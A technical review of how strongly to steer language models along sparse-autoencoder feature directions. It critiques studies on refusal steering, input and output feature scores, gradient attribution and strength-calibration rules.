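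An example with 75 selected features shows how large this bias can be. Fifteen of them form a cluster with a similarity of 0.4 to one another, and the other 60 are at right angles to all the other selected features. A further feature with a similarity of 0.4 to all 15 has a similarity of 0.48 to the average of the 75, while one with a similarity of 0.4 to a single isolated feature has only 0.03. The cluster would appear to be aligned with "refusal" even if it were about cooking. The real neighbours come from the whole SAE and needn't resemble this example, so the bias may account for only part of the result. A refusal direction computed from the difference between refused and accepted prompts would avoid the problem. The current alignment measure predicts α* less well than plain neighbour density does.

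### What the required strengths measure

The refusal counts come from a search for phrases such as "I cannot". On a sample of 160 answers, an independent judge agreed with 46 of the 47 refusals the search found. But the search found only 57.5 percent of all refusals, because it missed answers that declined in other words. At that detection rate, the true refusal rate has to rise by about 17 percentage points for the measured rate to rise by 10.

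Khan and colleagues argue that this makes their α* values too high and their correlations too weak. That follows if the search misses the same share of refusals for every feature. If one feature makes the model say "I cannot" and another makes it object to a harmful stereotype, the first will seem to need less steering strength even when both produce the same number of refusals. Features close to many others related to refusal might well produce standard phrases like "I cannot" more often, and the error would then strengthen the correlation.

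Filtering out broken text can also raise the measured refusal rate without any new refusals. Suppose the unsteered model refuses 40 of 100 requests, and steering breaks 24 of the 60 answers it would have given. Dropping those 24 leaves 40 refusals out of 76, or 53 percent, which is enough to reach the target. This is the worst case, because steering could just as easily break responses to requests the model would refuse, and most broken text probably occurs at high strengths. Scoring only the prompts that yield unbroken text at both strengths would rule out this effect.

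It's also unclear how much the choice of feature matters. In the 9B model at layer 20, 59 of the 75 features never fired on the 99 unsafe prompts used to study which features fire together. This is odd because the features were chosen for firing on unsafe prompts, and Khan and colleagues say the 99 came from the same pool as the prompts used for selection. Yet 73 of the 75 features raised refusals by 10 points. In Llama, all 300 features passed the output filter and reached the target. Both SAEs may contain many features relevant to refusal, or almost any sufficiently large push may make these models refuse more often. A comparison with random directions of the same length, such as those Lee and Heimersheim used, would distinguish these explanations, but *Look Before You Steer* doesn't include one.

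The study also includes a small comparison of the two test designs, and their results differ. In the 2B model with the larger SAE, the change in refusals at a strength of 1 had a correlation of −0.339 with α*, close to the −0.435 for neighbour density. The change at a strength of 5 didn't predict α* significantly. If every feature's curve kept rising and none of them crossed, the features that reached the target at lower strengths would also have larger effects at 5. Either the curves cross or the measurements are noisy, and either way a ranking by α* can't replace a ranking by effect at a given strength.

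### How hard the steering pushed

It isn't clear what a strength of 3 means in this study. The paper's equation adds α times the decoder direction to the state, so a strength of 3 moves the state by 3 if the direction has length 1. But when discussing depth, Khan and colleagues write that the residual norm scales the force of each coefficient, so the same grid of strengths pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, where the norm is about 188, as at layer 22, where it is about 75. Under the equation, the push would have the same length at both layers and would be a smaller fraction of the state at layer 24.

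Neither version fits well with other experiments. If the equation is right, strengths of 2 to 5 give a push of about 3 to 7 percent of the norm at layer 22, and a strength of 20 gives only 27 percent. That seems too weak to break so many answers, since Soo and colleagues saw little damage in Gemma 2 2B below a strength of about 40, although at an earlier layer. If α multiplies the whole norm, a strength of 2 gives a push twice as long as the state, but Louapre's Llama already wrote gibberish when the push was three quarters of the state's length. The code, which Khan and colleagues plan to release after a safety review, may have scaled the push by some smaller quantity.

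Within one layer, a factor common to all features leaves their order unchanged, so this uncertainty doesn't affect the correlations with geometry, but it does affect comparisons between layers and models. For example, Khan and colleagues conclude that steering becomes harder near the end of the network, partly because 46 of 100 features failed at layer 36 of the 9B model. If the push had a fixed length, those features may have failed only because the push was small relative to the state.

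They also tested only one behaviour, in one direction, and left off-target effects for later work. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, has since studied those effects in four models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The predictors included decoder geometry, activation statistics, which features fire together, and a feature's direct effect on token scores. They predicted how stable a feature's effect is across contexts, and how much it disturbs other features, better than the feature's frequency or activation size alone. Khan and colleagues had found that data on which features fire together gave no reliable information about the strength required, but such data may still help to predict side effects.

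## Why the same change acts more strongly through some features

Two decoder directions of length 1 can move a model's state equally far at the same layer and still change its behaviour by very different amounts. The simplest explanation is that the later layers respond more strongly to one direction than to the other. Let B be a numerical measure of behaviour, such as a token's logit (its score before the softmax), and treat it as a function of the state x at the steered layer. For a push α along feature i's direction dᵢ,

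B(x + αdᵢ) ≈ B(x) + α dᵢ·∇B + ½α² dᵢᵀ(∇²B)dᵢ

The gradient ∇B measures how fast B changes with each coordinate of the state, so dᵢ·∇B is the slope of B along the feature's direction. The last term is the curvature, or how that slope changes as the push grows. For small pushes, two features have equal effects only if their slopes are equal. Ordinary SAE training doesn't favor equal slopes, because the loss depends only on reconstruction and sparsity, not on what the later layers do with the state.

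The slopes can differ widely. Each slope equals the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the feature's direction. In a state with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the gradient. A feature with a cosine of 0.2 would have a slope about 13 times as steep as that of a typical random direction.

### Two directions and one token

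Suppose one direction raises a token's logit by 0.5 per unit of α and another raises it by 0.1, while the logits of all other tokens stay the same. At α = 8, the first direction raises the logit by 4, which multiplies the token's odds by about 55. The second raises it by 0.8, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2.

| Starting probability | After a push of 8 along the first direction | After a push of 8 along the second direction |
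|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 98% | 69% |

If a token starts at 1 percent probability, the first direction adds 35 percentage points and the second adds 1.2. If the token starts at 50 percent, the second direction adds 19 points, about 16 times as much, although its slope on the logit is the same. Someone who tested the strong direction on a rare token and the weak one on a common token could easily underestimate how much the two directions differ.

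The second direction needs a strength of 40 to match the effect of the first at 8. At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, 40 would be 2.7 times the residual norm, and steering with the Eiffel Tower feature already produced gibberish at a strength of 11. A feature with a shallow slope can therefore push behaviour in the right direction but never reach a fixed target, because the text becomes gibberish first.

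The accuracy of the estimate depends on the choice of B. In this example the logit is exactly linear in α, but the probability is not. The probability's slope is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit, or about 0.005 per unit for the first direction when p is 1 percent. For α = 8, the first-order estimate is 5 percent, and adding the curvature term raises it to 13 percent, still far below the true value of 36 percent. Log-odds are therefore a better measure for comparing features, at least when the behaviour is a choice between tokens.

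### Input and output features

Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which mainly fire on particular tokens in the text, from output features, which mainly raise the probability of particular next tokens. Their two scores both start from a list L of 20 tokens. To make this list, they apply the model's final normalisation to the feature's decoder direction, multiply the result by the unembedding matrix that turns final states into logits (a technique known as the logit lens), and keep the 20 tokens with the highest logits.

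The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on tokens in L:

S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ L}| / |T|

Here T contains the token with the highest activation in each of 20 to 100 sentences. For the output score, they run the prompt "In my experience," with and without steering and compare

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

where p and r are the probability and rank of the best-ranked token in L, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even at rank 100 the factor in brackets is 0.9996. In practice, the output score is roughly the probability of one token under strong steering.

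In Gemma 2, a layer 8 feature that fires on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it had no visible effect at low and medium strengths, and at a high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature associated with "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw" with text about a girl whose hair was a mess.

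The "primary" feature does change the output, but the tokens it makes more likely aren't in its list. Some features with high scores of both kinds behave similarly. One whose top token is "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. For such features, the slope is steep for words that usually follow the feature's own word, so a test that counts only the feature's own word would mostly miss the effect.

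Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer, for a total of 2,600 in the 2B model and 4,200 in the 9B model. In the first half of each network, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low.

The method may explain part of this shift. The logit lens skips the layers between the feature and the output. Few layers remain after a late feature, so its listed tokens are probably close to those whose logits it raises. An early feature passes through many more layers, which may cause it to raise the logits of quite different tokens. Arad and colleagues defend the lens by noting that early features often have coherent lists that match the tokens they fire on. That shows the lists describe the input well, but not that steering should promote those tokens.

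### How much filtering by output score helps

To test whether the output score identifies features that steer well, Arad and colleagues generated 20 tokens after each of 50 neutral openings, such as "The news mentioned", and counted how often tokens from the feature's list appeared. For each feature, they picked the factor with the highest ratio of this count to perplexity, excluding factors that produced more than three listed tokens per text.

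Without filtering, texts contained about 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens on average. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 percent of the features and raised the average by about 0.4. Random subsets of the same sizes did no better than the full set.

Roughly a third of this improvement comes from leaving out early and middle layers, since features from the later layers alone averaged about 0.8 before any filtering. Also, the output score and the success measure use the same 20 tokens. They agree partly for that reason, because a feature that makes one of those tokens very likely after one neutral prompt will usually produce it after others too.

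AxBench is a more independent test because a language model does the scoring. The scores below, out of 2, are for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as the benchmark reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
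| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as the benchmark reported it | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing their filtered features with the benchmark's own scores, but their unfiltered features already score higher than the benchmark's. Filtering accounts for 0.253 of the total gain of 0.355 at layer 20, or about 70 percent, but only 0.083 of 0.330 at layer 31, or 25 percent. They suggest that the rest may come from a different sample of instructions or from an unstable judge. The dip at layer 20 between thresholds of 0.001 and 0.01 also suggests that differences of a few hundredths mean little.

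Filtering also changes which concepts are scored, because the benchmark pairs each concept with one feature per layer, and removing a feature removes its concept from that layer's average. The other methods' scores cover all the concepts, including any for which the SAE has no good output feature. The filtered scores therefore show how well steering works when a suitable feature exists, but not whether SAEs are competitive on the whole benchmark.

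### What a single large factor can miss

Arad and colleagues calculate the output score at a factor of 10, while the best factors in their examples include 1.6, 4 and 6. A feature that works best at 1.6 is therefore scored at more than six times that strength. By then its target token may have lost probability to another token, as in the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. If that other token isn't in the list, the feature gets a low output score even though it has a usable range. A feature that needs a factor of 20 could also look inactive at 10.

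The formula counts only the best-ranked token. If strong steering gives each of the 20 listed tokens a probability of 5 percent, the model will produce only those tokens, yet the output score will be about 0.05. A feature for a topic or a style could easily spread its effect over many tokens like this, while a feature for a single word concentrates it. The output score is therefore a better guide to features that produce particular words than to features that change tone, honesty or willingness to refuse.

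One neutral prompt may also not represent the prompts people will use the feature on. Computing the score takes about 6 seconds per feature on one graphics processor, so repeating it at three factors and on several prompts would be practical for a few hundred candidates.

### How far the slope predicts real steering

The gradient offers a more direct test, because we can use it to calculate dᵢ·∇B for any measurable output B. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used the log-probability of the correct answer as B. They calculated the slope with one backward pass per prompt and averaged it over prompts to get what they call the attribution. They tested GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE each, on tasks such as naming capitals, adding numbers and working out who received an object.

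They added a multiple of the decoder direction at the last token of the prompt in one run and subtracted it in another, then divided the difference in B by the distance between the two states. Their unit was the standard deviation of the state's component along the decoder direction, across prompts with the same answer and length. This differs from the standard deviation of the feature's activation because the component varies even where the feature is inactive.

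For changes of a quarter of a standard deviation, the attribution matched the measured slope almost exactly. The table shows the results for larger changes. The middle column covers 756 feature-task pairs. The last column counts in how many of the 28 model-task combinations the feature with the largest attribution also had the largest measured slope. Choosing a feature at random would succeed in about 3.3 of the 28.

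| Size of the push | Attribution had the right sign | Attribution found the strongest feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 753 of 756 | 27 of 28 |
| 5 standard deviations | 739 of 756 | 19 of 28 |
| 10 standard deviations | 712 of 756 | 17 of 28 |
| 1 maximum activation | 95 to 98%, depending on the model | 16 of 28 |
| 5 maximum activations | – | 5 of 28 |

The attribution therefore predicts the direction of an effect over a wider range of changes than it predicts which feature is strongest. At 10 standard deviations, it still gave the right sign for 94 percent of pairs but failed to identify the strongest feature in 11 of 28 cases. At five times the maximum, it was hardly better than chance, and the measured slope differed from the attribution by more than half for 65 to 74 percent of pairs. Many of the demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet used features clamped to five times their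 maximum or more.

A change of ten standard deviations also has a smaller effect than you might expect. In a second set of 380 pairs, a change of a quarter of a standard deviation moved the answer's probability by a median of only 0.02 to 0.09 percent of its value. If the effect grew in proportion, ten standard deviations would move it by about 1 to 4 percent. That is much less than people usually want from steering, so good predictions at ten standard deviations don't show that the attribution works at useful strengths.

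Testing both signs also hides the curvature. Suppose a token has a probability of 50 percent and the direction from the earlier example raises its logit by 0.5 per unit, so its log-probability starts with a slope of 0.25. A push of 8 raises the log-probability by 0.67, and a push of −8 lowers it by 3.33. The two results differ by 4 over a distance of 16, which gives an average slope of 0.25. This matches the starting slope, so the attribution looks perfect, but it predicts a rise of 2.0 for the positive push, three times the real one. Guo and colleagues point out that their comparison doesn't assess pushes in one direction, which people use to steer.

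Even with these limits, the slope predicts a feature's effect far better than its activation pattern does. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9 percent. Switching off the feature with the strongest statistical association with the task raised this to 35.3 percent. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3 percent, even though it moved the state only a quarter as far. The attribution predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose this case as an illustration after their main analysis, but it is consistent with their wider results. Gradients predicted the sign of such effects in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for activations. Part of the gap arises because the activation-based method uses only the last token and predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there.

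In a second study, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a linear probe's direction from the residual stream at layer 20 flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1 percent of statements. Switching off 16 features that were both aligned with the probe and had a large gradient flipped it on 12.1 percent. Switching off the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe flipped it on only 6.8 percent, and switching off random features flipped it on 0.7 percent. Alignment with a meaningful direction helps to find influential features, and the gradient helps to tell which of the aligned features have strong effects.

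### The slope depends on the context

A feature's slope varies from prompt to prompt. Its decoder direction is fixed, but ∇B comes from the later layers, whose response depends on the rest of the prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this variation at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They switched off the same feature in many prompts and compared the resulting changes in the logits of all tokens. Removing a given feature always changes the SAE's reconstruction of the state along the same line, yet few features changed the logits in a consistent direction.

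The paper distinguishes features for stable information, such as which country a city is in, from features that help with an operation on the prompt, such as copying a word. The effects of the first kind often stayed within a few directions. Those of the second mostly spread across many directions, which makes sense because the right output depends on the word being copied.

A set of features can be essential to a task even if steering with any one of them doesn't push the model towards a particular word. In a task where the model had to match trigger words to labels, switching off nine such features together cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent. Switching off nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6 percent on average.

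Averaging over prompts makes a feature look weak if its effects point in different directions on different prompts. If the effects all have the same size and an average pairwise cosine of c, their average over many prompts is only √c times as large, or 32 percent for c = 0.1. A test that counts one kind of output can miss most of the effect, whereas the KL divergence that Lee and Heimersheim used would detect it on each prompt. Hoang and colleagues switched features off rather than amplifying them, so the effects of steering may vary more or less across prompts than the effects they measured.

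The size of the state also varies with context. In the Qwen model that *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* tested, the average residual norm was 1,577 over the prompt but about 840 over the model's answer. An added vector of norm 1,000 is 63 percent of the average norm over the prompt and 119 percent over the answer, so it turns the state much further while the model is writing.

### Four further explanations

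Researchers have proposed several causes for the difference in slopes between features. The evidence for most of them comes from related experiments rather than direct tests on single SAE features.

| Proposed cause | Could it separate features in the same layer? | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping neighbours | Yes | Correlations with required strength |
| A concept split across features | Yes, usually by a modest factor | Steering with groups of features |
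| Compensation by later layers | Only if it differs between features | Removal of attention heads and layers |
| Fewer layers left | No | One feature added at several layers |

#### Overlapping neighbours

Khan and colleagues suggest that features with many close neighbours need less strength because steering them also activates those neighbours. The first-order estimate has no separate term for neighbours, because dᵢ·∇B already includes the effect of any partial overlap between dᵢ and another direction that raises refusals.

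A direct test could remove the part of a decoder direction that it shares with its neighbours, rescale the rest to length 1 and steer with that. If steering then required much more strength, the shared part would be responsible for much of the effect. Khan and colleagues didn't run this test, so the explanation rests on correlations.

#### One concept split across several features

Larger SAEs often divide a broad concept among several similar features, which researchers call feature splitting. Each of these features might steer the model more weakly than a single feature for the whole concept would. If later layers respond to one direction, and n features at right angles to each other share it equally, steering with any one of them has 1/√n of the effect per unit of strength that steering along the direction itself has. Explaining a fivefold difference in required strength would take 25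 such features.

Split features usually resemble each other, so steering with only one of them loses less of the effect. If every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, each feature has a cosine of at least 0.71 with the group's average direction and needs at most 1.4 times the strength to move the same distance along that direction. Splitting of this kind can't by itself explain a fivefold difference.

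The difference can be much larger if the later layers respond to only one of the parts. Guo and colleagues give an example with two coordinates that always have the same value, where the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. In a real SAE, two features could fire on the same texts and have similar labels, even though the output is sensitive to changes in only one of them.

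Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested a practical consequence of splitting on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. They found that some features with low statistical scores still pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe for the target behaviour. Including the neighbours of top-ranked features in the selected set improved the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and selection method, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points.

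These gains support the idea that ranking features by activation misses useful ones. They don't show that two split features have equal effects at equal strength, because Liu and colleagues steered with whole sets of features. The researchers also weighted neighbours by similarity, so part of the gain could come from the new weights.

#### Compensation by later layers

Later layers sometimes compensate for a change in an earlier one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed the output of one attention layer, another layer made up for it. They also found that late MLP layers lower the probability of the most likely token. If the same mechanism responds to steering, it could counteract a feature that makes one token very likely more than a feature that spreads its effect across many tokens.

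Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models of several families and sizes compensate when a single attention head is removed. The compensation was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. They traced part of it to small groups of neurons and part to the final normalisation, which rescales what remains after a component is removed.

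The rescaling from normalisation can't explain much of the difference between features. In Llama, the residual norm is about 31 near the output. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 8 raises it to about 32, so normalisation shrinks everything else by only 3 percent. Any other perpendicular vector of that length would shrink it by the same amount.

The neurons are a more plausible cause, since they might counteract some directions more than others. The gradient is computed through all the later layers, so it already includes any compensation that begins with the smallest push. Compensation that starts only at larger strengths would make the effect nonlinear, which could explain why the attribution poorly predicts the effect of the strongest feature. Both studies removed parts of the model, so neither shows whether later layers compensate for some SAE features more than for others.

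#### Fewer layers left to act on the change

A vector added near the output has fewer layers in which to influence other computations, which could make late features weaker. The refusal results of Khan and colleagues near the end of Gemma 2 9B seem to suggest this, although the changes they made there may have been too small. Arad and colleagues found the opposite trend, with later features better at producing their listed tokens.

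Raising the probability of "hair" only requires increasing that token's logit, which a late layer can do directly, whereas refusing a request may depend on processing across several layers to assess the request and plan a reply.

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) separates the effect of the layer from that of the feature. It took the decoder direction of an influential feature at layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, and added it at earlier layers. The steering effect was about as strong as at layer 28. If the number of layers after the addition mattered most, the earlier additions should have had clearly larger effects.

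This result comes from a single feature, and the state usually has a smaller norm in earlier layers, so the same vector was probably a larger fraction of it there. A cleaner test would add several directions at several layers, each scaled to the same fraction of the state's norm at that layer. Even a clear effect of depth wouldn't explain why the same change acts more strongly through some features than others in the same layer.

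## Setting strengths for many features without a sweep for each

Testing one feature at 15 strengths on 50 prompts takes 750 answers, so a thousand features would take 750,000. Several rules set strengths from only a few measurements, but they aren't all designed to equalise the same thing.

| Rule for the strength | What it tries to make equal | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scale by the SAE's average activation | The push relative to typical activations in each model | One pass over reference text |
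| Use the feature's average on successful answers | Each feature's place in its natural range | Scored answers from the unsteered model |
| Divide the target effect by the feature's measured effect | The main effect on behaviour | A few steered runs per feature |
| Vary the strength with the prompt or token | The result on different inputs | An estimate of how much steering each input needs |

### Scaling by a model's typical activation

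In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026) steered small models towards medicine, finance and law with a method called ContrastiveSteer. For each feature, the method takes the average activation on up to 200 passages about the topic and subtracts the average on 200 Wikipedia passages. It sets negative differences to zero and divides the rest by the largest difference, which gives each feature a relevance weight sᵢ. Steering then adds αsᵢ to each feature's activation, so the most relevant feature receives the full α and one with a weight of 0.3 receives 0.3α.

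The overall strength for a model m is

α_m = α_ref · z̄_m / z̄_ref

where z̄ is the average of the SAE's non-zero activations on the reference text. The reference model is GPT-2 small, with α_ref = 5 and z̄_ref = 1.792, so the rule always uses about 2.8 times the average non-zero activation. An arbitrary rescaling of the SAE doesn't change the push, because α_m grows along with the activations.

Activation sizes differ enough between models to affect the choice of strength. In the SAE for Gemma 3 1B, non-zero activations average about 280, roughly 160 times the GPT-2 average, and a strength of 5 had no visible effect on the text. Joshi and colleagues compared the rule with a grid search. The gains below are increases in the text's similarity to passages about the topic.

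| Model | Best strength in the grid | Strength from the rule | Gain at the best strength | Gain at the rule's strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5 | 5.0 | 0.241 | 0.224 |
| Pythia 70M | 5 | 5.0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 500 | 792 | 0.239 | 0.232 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30 | 17.6 | 0.207 | 0.206 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the rule recovers at least 93 percent of the best possible gain. The 93 percent figure comes from GPT-2, where both strengths are 5, so the calibration can't have caused the loss. Pythia is also an easy case because its SAE has almost the same activation scale as GPT-2's. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the two Gemma models, and apparently from one topic, since the gains match those reported for medicine. In a separate test by layer, one GPT-2 layer scored 86 percent.

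The rule's strength was 1.6 times the best one for one Gemma model and 0.6 times for the other, yet almost none of the gain was lost, so the topic score must be fairly flat around its peak. The rule finds the right order of magnitude, which is useful when the best strength is 5 for one model and 500 for another, but the test doesn't show any greater precision. The paper doesn't list the strengths in its grid, and its sample of "calibrated" text from Gemma 3 1B uses the grid's optimum of 500 instead of the rule's 792.

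The topic score also rises with topic vocabulary, whether or not the text makes sense. In GPT-2's financial text, only 7.8 percent of two-word sequences were distinct, and one sample continuation is mostly dollar amounts. Joshi and colleagues report that perplexity rises substantially at the strengths that maximise the topic score. Those strengths are probably too high for anyone who needs readable answers.

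The rule puts models on a common scale, but features get different strengths only through their relevance weights. Those weights depend on when a feature fires, so two features with the same weight get the same strength even if one has five times the effect on the output. The total change to the state also depends on how many features are relevant. If one feature has a weight of 1, 24 others have a weight of 0.5, and their directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the state moves by 2.6α, compared with α for the top feature alone.

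#### Contamination as a warning sign

Joshi and colleagues also propose a measure called contamination, meant to show when steering has failed. It is the average, over all tokens and features, of

z′ᵢ(1 − sᵢ)

where z′ᵢ is the activation after steering. Activation on irrelevant features counts in full, and activation on the most relevant feature doesn't count at all.

| Setting | Strength | Contamination | Change in topic score | Share of distinct two-word sequences |
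|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, medicine | 50 | 0.332 | about 0 | 0.720 |
| Gemma 3 1B, medicine | 500 | 0.301 | +0.238 | 0.576 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 30 | 0.270 | +0.207 | 0.325 |
| Gemma 2 2B, law | 100 | 1.029 | −0.075 | 0.230 |
| GPT-2 small, finance | 5 | 0.002 | +0.315 | 0.078 |

Contamination clearly shows the collapse at strength 100, but it differs little between steering that did nothing (0.332) and steering that worked (0.301). This is partly because steering adds αsᵢ(1 − sᵢ) to each feature's term in the formula. That amount is never negative, so raising the strength on a fixed text cannot lower contamination. The small drop in Gemma 3 must come from the change in the text.

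The measure also missed the repetition in GPT-2's financial text. Its values aren't comparable between models because it uses raw activations. Gemma 3's contamination is about 150 times GPT-2's, close to the ratio of their activation scales. In practice, diagnosis relies mostly on the topic score and the share of distinct sequences, which both require generated text.

### Using the values a feature reaches when the model succeeds

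Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, take each strength from the feature's own behaviour. They let the model answer up to 4,000 questions, record every feature's activation on the generated tokens, and correlate it with whether the answer was right. In the main version, they pick the feature with the highest positive correlation in each layer. Its strength is

cᵢ = average activation of feature i over the successful answers

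and they add cᵢdᵢ to the residual stream from the last token of the prompt onwards.

This rule is meant to keep each feature near a value it reaches in successful answers. However, the average includes successful answers in which the feature was inactive. A feature that fires at 10 in a tenth of successful answers gets a strength of 1, the same as a feature that always fires at 1. The method also adds the value instead of clamping to it, so a feature already at cᵢ ends up at 2cᵢ.

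#### Why some of these strengths are so small

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) reused 16 of the published features for Llama 3.1 8B, one in each of 16 layers. The features came from MMLU-Pro, the harder, ten-option version of MMLU, and their strengths range from 0.342 to 1.120. At layer 15 the strength is 0.425, a twentieth of the 8.5 that Louapre used at the same layer of the Instruct model to make it mention the Eiffel Tower. If the decoder directions have length 1 and the residual norms are similar to the Instruct model's, each steering vector is only 1 to 5 percent as long as the residual vector it is added to, while Louapre's was more than half as long.

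Part of the difference disappears when the 16 vectors are added up. If later layers don't change them, their sum has a length of 2.7 when they are at right angles to each other and 10.3 when they all point the same way. That is between 9 and 33 percent of the norm near the output, which is about 31.

The tasks also differ in how large a push they need. A multiple-choice answer is a single token, and a small push can change it when two options are nearly tied. If the right option has a probability of 45 percent and a wrong one 55 percent, a shift of 0.2 in log-odds makes them equal. A topic word that starts at one in ten thousand needs a shift of 9.2, 46 times as much, to reach 50 percent. Topic steering also has to work against the prompt and keep the topic present over hundreds of tokens.

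The small strengths have modest effects. Cho and colleagues steered one feature in each of 31 layers of Llama, which raised its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 32.1 to 34.7 percent. Steering corrected 100 wrong answers but made 45 correct ones wrong.

The rule doesn't always give small strengths. The strengths for refusing harmful HarmBench requests reach 61.6 in Gemma 2 2B. At layers 22 and 24 they are 19.0 and 50.3, each about a quarter of the residual norm that Khan and colleagues gave for that model. In Llama, the refusal strengths from layer 20 onwards are only about 3 to 17 percent of the norm, under the same assumptions as before. Natural values didn't produce equal effects in the two models. Refusals rose by 27 percentage points in Gemma, from 46.6 to 73.8 percent, and by 17 in Llama, from 0.7 to 17.9 percent. Weaker steering in Llama may explain some of that gap, but so may its lower starting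 rate, since it is a base model without safety training.

#### How close the natural value is to collapse

Cho and colleagues tested the refusal strengths in Gemma 2 2B by multiplying all of them by a common factor.

| Factor | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
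| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

The paper recommends a factor of 1, because 1.5 adds many false refusals and no correct ones. This makes the natural value a sensible starting point here. Half the natural value is also defensible, because going from 0.5 to 1 adds 6 points of correct refusals but 12 points of false ones. The paper's statement that refusals of harmless requests remain low is hard to reconcile with their rise from 2.4 to 21.9 percent. The model collapses at twice the natural value, so steering every layer leaves little margin for error.

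A feature's "natural value" also depends on how its activations over a long answer are combined into one number. Cho and colleagues normally take the maximum over the answer's tokens. When they used the average instead, the refusal rate on HarmBench fell to zero. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, strengths based on the maximum were too large for steering to stay stable over long answers, so they used the average. Even then, accuracy fell from 54.4 percent to a mean of 40.3 percent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 24 points. They suggest that different steps of a calculation need different steering.

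#### Strengths that work alone may not work together

Setting each strength separately assumes that the effects add up. Ma and colleagues tested this by switching the 16 features on in 1,024 combinations and measuring accuracy on 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions. They used half the combinations to fit a model that gives each feature one fixed effect, then used it to predict accuracy for the other half. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the measured accuracy and left 64 percent of the variance unexplained. Adding a term for every pair of features raised the correlation to 0.78 and cut the unexplained variance to 39 percent.

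Effects added up far better when Ma and colleagues removed features that were already active in a single layer and measured either the difference between two logits or one token's logit. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the additive model's average rank correlation was 0.98. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the outcome they measured. Accuracy changes only when one option overtakes another, so two interventions that are each too weak to change an answer can change it together, even if their effects on the logits add up exactly.

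The pairwise model needs 120 extra terms for 16 features and 4,950 for 100. For large sets, testing the intended combination directly takes less work.

### Calibrating by measured effect

If the goal is equal effects, the obvious rule is to measure them. Let mᵢ be the change in behaviour that feature i produces per unit of strength, and T the change wanted. Then

αᵢ = T / mᵢ

For the two directions in the previous section, a target logit rise of 4 gives the strengths found there, 8 and 40. The formula is exact only if the response is linear, so mᵢ should be measured near the intended strength. Gradients take less compute than this test, but Guo and colleagues found that they poorly predict which feature has the strongest effect under large pushes.

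An early method built on measured effects is SAE-Targeted Steering, which Chalnev, Siu and Conmy introduced in 2024 in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. As Soo and colleagues describe it, the method fits a linear model

ŷ = xM + b

where x is a steering vector and ŷ is the predicted effect on the activation of every SAE feature. To steer with one feature, it uses M to find a vector that should raise that feature and disturb others less. A correction based on b counteracts effects that the linear model predicts for any vector at all.

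A targeted vector can differ a lot from the feature's decoder direction. Soo and colleagues compared the two on a combined score for behaviour and coherence, using nine steering goals in each of two models. In Gemma 2 2B, decoder directions averaged 0.14 and targeted vectors for the same features averaged 0.37. In the 9B model, the averages were 0.23 and 0.35. For the goal "London" in the 2B model, the decoder direction scored 0.004 and the targeted vector 0.557. The targeted vector did worse in only two of the 18 comparisons, so for some features a better direction may help more than a better strength.

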